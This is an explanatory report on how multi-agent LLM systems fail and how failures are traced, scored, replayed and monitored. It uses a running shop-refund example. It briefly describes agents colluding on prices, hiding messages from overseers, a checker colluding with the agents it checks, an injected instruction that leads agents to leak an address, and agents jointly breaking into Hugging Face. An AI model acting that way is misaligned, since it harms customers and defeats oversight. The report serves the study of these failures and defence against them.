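An agent usually receives another agent's conclusion without any indication of how uncertain it is. If the intake agent misreads a smudged receipt and writes that the kettle cost £90, the policy agent sees the price but not that the receipt was hard to read. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how far such errors spread by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measuring what share of the agents adopted it. In chains built with LangChain and MetaGPT, the statement spread from one agent to the next. Agents give instructions more weight than messages from other agents, so the experiment may overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread.

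Errors spread faster when an agent hears them from several others. In a simplified version of the paper's model, each of $k$ messages has a chance $q$ of persuading the agent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each message has a chance $q$ of 30% of persuading the agent, three messages persuade it 66% of the time. The increase would be reasonable if the three senders had checked the price separately, but if they all copied it from the intake agent, the second and third messages contain no new evidence.

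An unsupported claim can also come to look more certain as it passes through a system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

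Other failures come from what agents leave out. Suppose the intake agent summarises a long conversation as "customer wants £40 back for a cracked kettle" and omits that she has already accepted a replacement. The policy agent applies the rules correctly to the summary it received and approves the refund. Neither agent has stated anything false, so it is harder to tell which step caused the failure.

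Instructions that are sensible separately can still conflict. The shop might tell its intake agent to settle every complaint in one conversation, and its policy agent to send back any case that lacks a receipt. If a customer has lost her receipt, the two agents could pass her case back and forth indefinitely, or the intake agent might guess the price she paid to settle the complaint.

Permissions combine in a similar way. For example, the intake agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the shop, while a separate notification agent can email anyone but can't read the records. Neither could leak an address alone. If they exchange messages, though, a malicious instruction in a courier's note could cause the intake agent to pass on the address and the notification agent to send it. A system with ten agents has only ten permission lists to review, but it has 45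 pairs of agents and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Instead of reviewing every group, it is simpler and more cautious to treat all agents that can exchange messages as a single agent with all their permissions.

Drawing on earlier safety research, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. Testing each agent separately is still useful, but it can't replace testing the whole system.

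### What recorded failures have in common

The best-known catalogue of these failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. From a close analysis of 150 traces, they derived 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups:

- System design: for example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
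- Misalignment between agents: an agent doesn't ask for clarification, ignores what another agent told it or restarts the conversation.
- Task verification: the system doesn't check its result, or checks it badly.

To test whether people could apply these categories consistently, three annotators independently labelled the same 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

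$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If annotators would agree half the time by chance, for instance, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on 94% of labels. That is high, but it was measured on only 15 traces, and a language model labelled the full collection. Agreement also can't show that fixing a labelled fault would have made the task succeed.

According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 41.8% of failures in an earlier version of the catalogue, with just over 200 traces, were in the first group, 36.9% in the second and 21.3% in the third. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often multi-agent systems fail or whether a single agent would have done better.

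In the seven frameworks, agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different parties and keep private records. Some of the 14 failures, such as losing shared history, can't occur there because the agents have no shared history. Other failures occur that aren't in the catalogue, such as an agent never discovering that another has a needed capability. A shop that connects its agents to a courier's through A2A is closer to this second setting, so the catalogue would be an incomplete checklist for it.

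### When agents agree too early

A popular way to reduce errors is to have several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in such debates. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations, ethical judgements and programming. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 that had gone beyond one round. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels agreed fairly closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 debates.

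The researchers found failures of recovery, such as ignoring a correction, in 94.9% of the failed debates. This figure is less surprising than it looks, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from something. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative:

| Error found in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
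| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination error | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of any type. A single error therefore doesn't necessarily ruin the result, contrary to the assumption behind the simple arithmetic. The other rows are harder to interpret. The labelling model wasn't given the outcome of each debate, but if it could work out the right answer itself, it may have labelled agreement "premature" mainly when the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

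The agents' starting positions avoid this problem, because the answers themselves determine who was right. The group reached the right answer in about 34% of debates where the initial majority was wrong, and lost it in about 9% of those where the majority was right. Overall, debate raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 56%, with especially large gains on medical questions, but on ethical judgements it lowered the share from 70.5% to 61.5%. Debate can thus be worthwhile and still silence the one agent that was right, which happened more than twice as often as that agent changing the group's answer.

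Letting the agents retrieve documents made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Going from three agents to seven brought no significant gain, and assigning them explicit roles had no detectable effect. Organizing the agents in a hierarchy made the group's answers swing back and forth less but didn't reduce failures. These results make sense if the usual problem was a missing fact, because adding agents doesn't help when none of them has it.

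The debaters were open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They also mostly exchanged answers and reasons, whereas many working agents coordinate through files and tools. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge the second limit. Their results are better evidence about panels of agents that review a decision than about teams that write software or process refunds.

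### When several agents do better than one

To find out when extra agents help, researchers need to compare a team with a single agent that has the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. It tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. Agents in decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with direct messages between helpers.

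| Task | One agent succeeds | Change with independent agents | Change with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debating agents did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all tasks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but results varied widely among them.

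The outcome seems to depend on whether the work divides naturally. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, however, takes three short steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up computing budget that the single agent could spend on the task. A company willing to pay for more computing might avoid some of the loss, so the comparison mainly measures what each system can do with a fixed computing budget.

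Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, because a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them and debating agents still did better. The threshold comes from a statistical model, as the ratio of two estimated effects:

$$P^{*} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

The threshold is expressed in standard deviations from the average and corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. But the numerator, the effect of adding agents, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the denominator were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the term that passes their strictest checks shows instead that tasks which are easy for one agent are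 also easier for teams. The 45% figure is a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first, but it is too uncertain to determine a system's design.

The study is also known for its figures on how errors grow. They are 4.4-fold with a lead agent, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams, 7.8-fold among debating agents and 17.2-fold among independent agents. These don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, which would be impossible, since the single agent already failed more than half the time. They are "trace-level" estimates of the extra work that errors cause, derived from the text the agents produced. For failed tasks, the researchers put the growth at only about 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold. The average success rates, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for one agent, give a similar answer:

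$$\frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466} \approx 1.18$$

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the figures 17.2 and 4.4 next to its limit on failure probabilities, but they measure something different. These trace-level figures also had no significant effect of their own on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. They do support ranking teams that check their work above teams that simply join their answers.

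When agents checked one another, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on the financial task. These reductions are much closer to the weak checker's in the refund example than to the strong one's, although the study counted errors over a whole task, not at each step as in the example. Checking worked best against omissions. Agents that worked independently left out needed context in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% under a lead agent. Coordination failed most often in hybrid teams, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a lead agent alone.

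### Agents that share a model

Checking is weakest when the checker tends to be wrong about the same things as the agent it checks. Suppose both use the same model and each would misjudge 5% of cases alone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then the chance that the checker misses an error the agent has made is

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,\rho$$

If the checker's errors are uncorrelated with the agent's, the checker misses 5% of the agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it misses 52.5%, even though its accuracy is still 95%. The weak checker described earlier, which misses 80%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79. A high score when tested alone is therefore poor evidence that a model will be a good checker, so the developer has to test it on the mistakes the agent makes.

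Pitre and colleagues found that teams of agents built on one model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, but fewer communication failures. They suggest that agents with the same model understand each other easily but share blind spots. Their data fit that explanation, but they didn't directly measure whether the agents made the same mistakes on the same questions.

Mixing models is the obvious remedy, but the results so far have been modest. Kim and colleagues ran a small trial with 13 mixed teams on the web-browsing task. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. Adding a model with different blind spots may still do more harm than good if it makes many more mistakes overall.

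Ordinary code, such as the refund service's limit on payments, is a more dependable kind of diversity. The limit doesn't depend on an assessment of the cracked lid, so it won't repeat the model's mistake. But code can check only what someone has reduced to a rule, so the shop still needs another way to catch errors of judgement.

The shop may not know that its agents share a model. If it hires another company's agent to give a second opinion on large refunds, that agent may call the same hosted model as the shop's own agent, and its messages might not show this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of connecting many agents. When businesses across an industry share a model, one fault can affect many of them on the same day. Each shop would see only a slight rise in its own wrong refunds, and nobody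 would see the total across all the shops.

### Agents with different goals

The refund agents all work for the same shop. Hammond and colleagues take a broader view and divide failures between agents into three classes, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two of the shop's agents might each pay the same refund.
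- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The shop's agent and the customer's agent might break off talks, although both owners would have accepted £30.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where they shouldn't. Pricing agents at two rival shops might learn to keep kettles expensive.

Making each agent faithful to its owner would help with the first class but not necessarily with the other two. For example, agents that colluded on prices could serve their owners well at the customers' expense.

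Evidence from outside experiments is uneven. Developers are familiar with miscoordination, and the GitHub discussions that Wang and colleagues collected include cases of agents calling each other until they reached a limit. For collusion, Hammond and colleagues' real-market example is German petrol pricing, which involved pricing algorithms rather than language-model agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies collusion between language models, but in Cournot markets, a standard economic model in which competing firms choose how much to produce. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated during a security evaluation, is a closer example of unwanted cooperation between today's agents, though it was not much like price-fixing.

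Hammond and colleagues' examples of conflict are social dilemmas (in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does), military uses, and coercion and extortion. Such failures require interaction between agents acting for different owners. In early 2025, they described advanced multi-agent systems as rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. The shortage of cases from that period is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave as such interactions become common. Conflict may also be hard to recognise, because an agent that rejects a bad offer is doing its job.

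Collusion is the hardest of the three to oversee. Agents could in principle hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, and an agent assigned to check others might collude with them. Reading the trace would then not be enough, so an overseer would also have to check outcomes, such as whether prices stay high when costs fall.

### Whether better models will remove these failures

Better models are most likely to fix the failures that the model itself caused. *MASLab* (2025) examined why AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, did unusually badly with a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures happened because the model didn't produce output in the required format, so the system never reached an answer. Stronger models are much better at following formats, so this problem should mostly disappear. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models did better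 in every arrangement they tested.

Higher reliability at each step has a large effect too. At 99% per step, the five-step refund service would succeed 95% of the time without any checker. The difficulty is that people give better models longer tasks. With fifty independent steps at 99% each, the success rate is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

This is lower than the five-step service's overall success rate at 95% per step. Better models will make today's tasks safer, but developers can lose that gain by attempting harder ones.

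Some failures don't depend on a model making a mistake. A perfect policy agent would still approve the second remedy for the cracked kettle if nobody told it about the replacement. The two agents with separate permissions could still together leak an address, although better models might be harder to trick. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, changing the model affected how often teams failed overall but had no significant effect on premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections. Their models were all fairly weak, so this is limited evidence about much stronger ones.

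Better models might also remove failures between agents by making teams unnecessary. If one agent can handle the whole refund, there is no other agent for it to mislead. This follows from Kim and colleagues' results on tasks that a single agent already does well, and it agrees with OpenAI's advice to start with one agent. But companies also divide work for reasons unrelated to ability, and those divisions will remain however good the models become. The courier won't let the shop's agent run inside its systems, and the shop may want the agent that reads strangers' messages to have no access to payments.

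The evidence on current models is thin. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The researchers also tested newer models that they had not used to fit their predictions and found similar differences between the arrangements, but only on the web-browsing task. A convincing test would run the same teams on the same tasks with 2025 and late-2026 models and count each kind of failure separately. If formatting errors vanished while omissions and early agreement remained, developers would know that a model upgrade can't replace better handovers and checks.

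## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

Suppose the refund service pays £40 to a customer who had already accepted a replacement kettle. To fix the fault, the shop has to find out which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. In 2025, language models named the responsible agent about half the time and the exact step about one time in seven. By August 2026, the best method named the step in 55% of short runs, but no method reached 30% on long ones. Some failures also have no single agent or step that caused them.

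### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the task formally. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Now take the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ and replace it with a correct one. Everything before step $t$ stays the same, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the corrected run, the error is decisive when

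$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. A mistake that the system later recovers from is not decisive, because the run would have succeeded anyway.

This definition refers to a run that never happened. The trace may show that the intake agent left the replacement out of its summary and that the policy agent then approved the refund, but it can't show whether the policy agent would still have approved it with a complete summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. An investigator has to run the corrected version, probably several times, because a model may choose differently each time.

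### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and people designed the other, a general-purpose team of five agents called Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They didn't rerun the systems with the decisive steps corrected, so the labels rest on careful judgement about whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

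The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. This used about 17,000 tokens per Magentic-One log. It was the best method for agents, at 53.5%, and the worst for steps, at 8.7%.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. This used about 88,000 tokens. It was the best method for steps, at 14.2%, but it can stop at an early mistake that did no harm.
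- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half. It used about 35,000 tokens and its accuracy fell between the other two. If it picks the wrong half once, it can't recover.

These accuracies are averages over both kinds of system and over tests with and without the right answer to the original question given to the models. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would name the right agent 20.6% of the time and the right step 11.6% of the time. The models were much better than chance at naming agents but barely better at naming steps. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

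Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report much higher scores on the same benchmark. In this table, no method received the right answer to the question:

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
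| GPT-4o, best of the three methods for each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer, a specially trained model | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, all at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, which arranges the log as a causal hierarchy | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Better models account for much of the progress. With the whole log in one prompt, step accuracy on the generated teams rose from 13.5% for GPT-4o to 46.4% for Claude Opus 5. But Who&When has been public since May 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its labels in training. The benchmark is also small. It has only 58 Magentic-One logs, so a figure of 29.3% represents just 17 of them.

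Larger benchmarks have other weaknesses. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was inserted into each. This gives the labels a causal basis, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that gave away where the errors were, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have several acceptable answers.

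### Trained tracers and communication structure

AgenTracer's developers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to find decisive errors. They produced the training labels by inserting faults into successful runs and by replaying failed runs with changes. A model this small takes little compute to run, but producing the labels adds work beforehand. Claude Opus 5 with a plain prompt now locates the decisive step more accurately, although AgenTracer is still better at naming the responsible agent in Magentic-One's runs. *StepFinder* (2026) replaces the language model with a small sequence model and reports better results than the prompted models in its comparison.

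Trained models may learn the quirks of particular frameworks instead of general signs of failure. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers to recognise types of failure. Both lost more than half of their score on a framework they had not seen in training. This is only indirect evidence about tracers such as AgenTracer, because recognising a type of failure is a different task from finding the step that caused it.

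Another method, from Bakish and colleagues, uses two agents. The first turns the log into a graph that records what each part of the run received and produced, and which errors it inherited. The second starts at the visible failure and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms the link. The method takes many model calls per failure, and a wrong link in the graph could mislead the second agent.

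Much simpler structure can also help. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the generated teams from 20.6% to 48.4%, although it added no new information. Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, probably because the strongest models can infer most of this structure without the grouping.

Liu and colleagues' system, MAScope, uses communication structure more cheaply. It sorts a team into one of four patterns, such as a chain or a group around a central agent, then gives a small model a list of failures common in that pattern, based on rates from 400 earlier traces. On 851 traces, this doubled the small model's macro-F1 score from 0.173 to 0.346. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common failure types equal weight. A larger model scored 0.372 without the extra information, but the small model would cost about 6% as much over 1,000 runs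 of a team with a fixed structure.

MAScope identifies the type of failure but not the agent or step that caused it. It also depends on recognising the team's structural pattern, which it did correctly for 94% of the main traces but only 77% when all four patterns came from a single framework. In the main data, each pattern came from only one framework, so some of the apparent link between structure and failure may be due to the frameworks. A team that changes its structure during a run would be even harder to classify.

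### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests the counterfactual directly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, apply it to a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ for one step $t$. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a placebo. If $Y_j$ is 1 when attempt $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

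$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When runs were restarted from random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. The best of 13 models improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

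It can be hard to settle on a single step as the cause of a failure. In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email at step 43 led to five successes out of five, compared with one for the placebo. Looking up an order at step 34 led to three out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, the cause would be step 34 if three successes out of five are enough to count as a success, and step 43 if they aren't.

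Five attempts are also a small sample for a single incident. A change that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty. Each diagnosis already takes ten continuations of the agent, and an investigator who wanted more certainty would have to run more.

The method requires an environment that software can restore exactly, which is much easier in a simulated shop than in a real one. It also tests only whether a change repairs the run, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair may not be at the earliest cause.

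Some failures have no step that made them inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of simulated airline and retail service. They looked for the first database change that put the correct result out of reach, and found one in only 66 runs. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped too early, when it could still have finished the task. Labels for such runs usually place the failure at the end. A rule that always names the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in the data they tested. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

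### A refund with two sufficient causes

The refund for the replaced kettle could have two causes, either of which would be enough on its own. Suppose the policy agent wrongly approves £40 at step 4. At step 6, the payment agent is supposed to check for an approval before paying, but it pays without checking.

| | Payment agent reads the decision | Payment agent pays without looking |
|---|---|---|
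| **Policy agent refuses** | No payment | Wrong payment |
| **Policy agent approves** | Wrong payment | Wrong payment (what happened) |

Correcting either agent's mistake alone doesn't stop the payment. The payment agent ignores the policy agent's decision, and if it did check the decision, it would find an approval. If every other action stays fixed, neither error is decisive, so the failure can't be traced to a single agent or step.

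Zhang and colleagues avoid this result because their definition also adjusts the actions that follow a corrected step. Correcting step 4 therefore repairs step 6 too, and the shop keeps its money, whereas correcting step 6 leaves the earlier approval in place. The definition assigns all the blame to the policy agent, but only because that agent's mistake came first.

Replaying the run might lead to a third answer. If the investigator corrects the policy agent's output at step 4 and lets the payment agent choose again, the result depends on how often the payment agent pays without looking at that output. If it does so in 90% of runs, the correction prevents only 10% of wrong payments.

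*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that blames a later agent for missing an error it had the job of catching. If the shop had told its payment agent to check every refund against the customer's record, the blame would move to step 6, so which agent is blamed would depend on the wording of the payment agent's instructions.

Failures with several causes may be common. Pitre and colleagues let each failed debate have several error labels because they often found more than one cause. In the refund case, identifying only one faulty agent would leave the other fault in place, so the shop needs to fix both.

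### Dividing a group failure into shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each action a share of the outcome instead of picking one culprit. In the refund case, each of the two mistakes would get half. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to simulated events such as market crashes, which may result from the behaviour of many agents. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all actions, and let $v(S)$ be the damage when the actions in $S$ happen as recorded and safe actions, chosen by experts, replace the rest. The share of action $a$ is

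$$\phi(a)=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|\Omega|-|S|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The method starts with only safe actions, restores the real ones one at a time, and measures how much damage each one adds. It then averages each action's added damage over every possible order of restoring them.

In an invented example, three trading agents, A, B and C, sell the same share and its price falls by 30%. The safe action is to keep the share. The price would fall by 6% if only A or only B sold, and would not fall if only C sold. It would fall by 18% if A and B sold, 12% if A and C sold, and 6% if B and C sold.

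| Order in which the sales are restored | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **14** | **11** | **5** |

The shares add up to the whole 30% fall. C's sale would have caused no fall on its own, but C gets 5 points because its sale made the others more damaging. If a fall of more than 25% counts as a crash, any one agent could have prevented it by not selling while the others still sold. All three errors would then be decisive, and under the earliest-error rule, the blame would fall on whoever sold first.

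Three actions require eight combinations, and each additional action doubles the number. Tang and colleagues tested their method on four agents acting over five steps, which gives 20 actions and 1,048,576 combinations. Sampling 1,000 random orders produced shares very close to the exact ones but still takes roughly 20,000 simulated runs.

In the simulations, a small group of agents usually contributed most of the risk. In a simulated economy, most of the risk often built up long before the event, but in a simulated social network it appeared just before it.

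The shares depend on which safe actions the experts choose. The method also replays the remaining actions as recorded, so it ignores how agents would have reacted. If A had not sold, for example, B might have seen a steadier price and not sold either.

### Records that make a replay possible

An investigator can use these methods only if someone kept the right records before the failure. Chen and colleagues tested this on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. With only the agents' outputs, a model identified the right step in about 17% of cases. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30%. The ability to rerun parts of the system added only 3 percentage points. Complete records are therefore worth keeping even if nobody expects to replay a run.

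For a replay, the shop would need to keep:

- the full input and output of every model call, including the instructions, tool descriptions and settings, as they stood after any shortening of the context
- the exact versions of the models, framework, tools and the shop's own code
- everything the tools returned, including error messages and delays
- the state of the customer records, stock and payments before each step that changed them
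- each human approval, with what the person saw at the time
- hidden program state, such as the clock, stored memory and the position in any sequence of random numbers.

The first item is practical at scale. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public collection of 241,674 model calls, recorded in enough detail for software to resend each request.

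It is easy to forget to save an environment's position in its random sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, but they left out the position in the random sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing copies with each other is therefore a poor test of a replay, and an investigator should first check that an unchanged replay reproduces the original run.

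Models on a provider's servers are harder to replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated a few requests to a hosted model with the same text and random seed, and the answers differed in all four comparisons, though that is a tiny sample. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of an investigation, as with OpenAI's September fix to GPT-6 Sol. If the original model is still available, the investigator can run the corrected and uncorrected versions many times and compare their success rates. If it isn't, the replay shows how a different model behaves, which is weaker evidence about the original failure.

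Tools cause a similar problem. The shop can't resend real payments to test a theory, so it needs a test copy of the payments server or a record of the server's replies. Recorded replies work only while the changed run makes the same requests as the original. If the corrected policy agent asks the courier's agent a new question, the record contains no answer, and the shop can't restore the courier's systems to their earlier state. Unless the courier kept its own records and agrees to help, the investigator can test changes only to the shop's agents.

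## Monitoring agents while they run

A monitor has much less time than an investigator. Software can check far more actions than people can, but it raises many false alarms. Checking agents one by one can also miss what they do together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

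### What a trace records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records that running software produces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, the work of agents, and the text that goes in and out. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to finish. Each span has its own number, the number of the span that started it, and a trace ID that it shares with every other span in the run. A simplified trace of one refund might look like this:

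| Span | Started by | Operation | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | The refund run begins | The customer's request and the software versions |
| 2 | 1 | The intake agent calls its model | The full input and output, and which model answered |
| 3 | 1 | The intake agent looks up the order | The order number sent and the record returned |
| 4 | 1 | The intake agent hands over to the policy agent | The history it passed on |
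| 5 | 4 | The policy agent questions the courier's agent | The question and the answer |
| 6 | 4 | The policy agent hands over to the payment agent | The decision and the history |
| 7 | 6 | A staff member approves £40 | Who approved it and what they saw |
| 8 | 6 | The payment agent calls the payments server | The amount and the receipt |

At span 5, the shop's software can send the trace ID and span number with its question. If the courier's software keeps these identifiers, it will record span 5 as the starting point of its spans, and anyone with both records can link the two. Otherwise, an investigator has to match the records by time and content. The identifiers are only references, so they don't give the shop access to the courier's record.

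OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 separated calls to a remote agent from work done by an agent in the same program. But under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software that already used the older conventions should keep them unless its user opts in to the new ones. Both names for the supplier field are therefore likely to remain in use, and a monitor that searches for only one will miss some calls.

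In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. A company can use them now, but it should expect to rewrite some of its searches and alerts.

### Who holds which part of the record

In the refund example, the shop can record every span in the table but not what happened inside the courier's agent. The model's provider receives the text of each model call. The payments company knows whether the money moved but not why.

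Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what a model provider can and can't see. Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product, but it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session when customers build agents on its models. So it studied 998,481 of these customers' tool calls one at a time. When a customer's agent ordered a financial trade, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result afterwards.

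The deployer lacks different information. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a service on which businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. OpenAI knows more about ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model and the scaffold and can see how people use the product, but it has limited control over outside tools.

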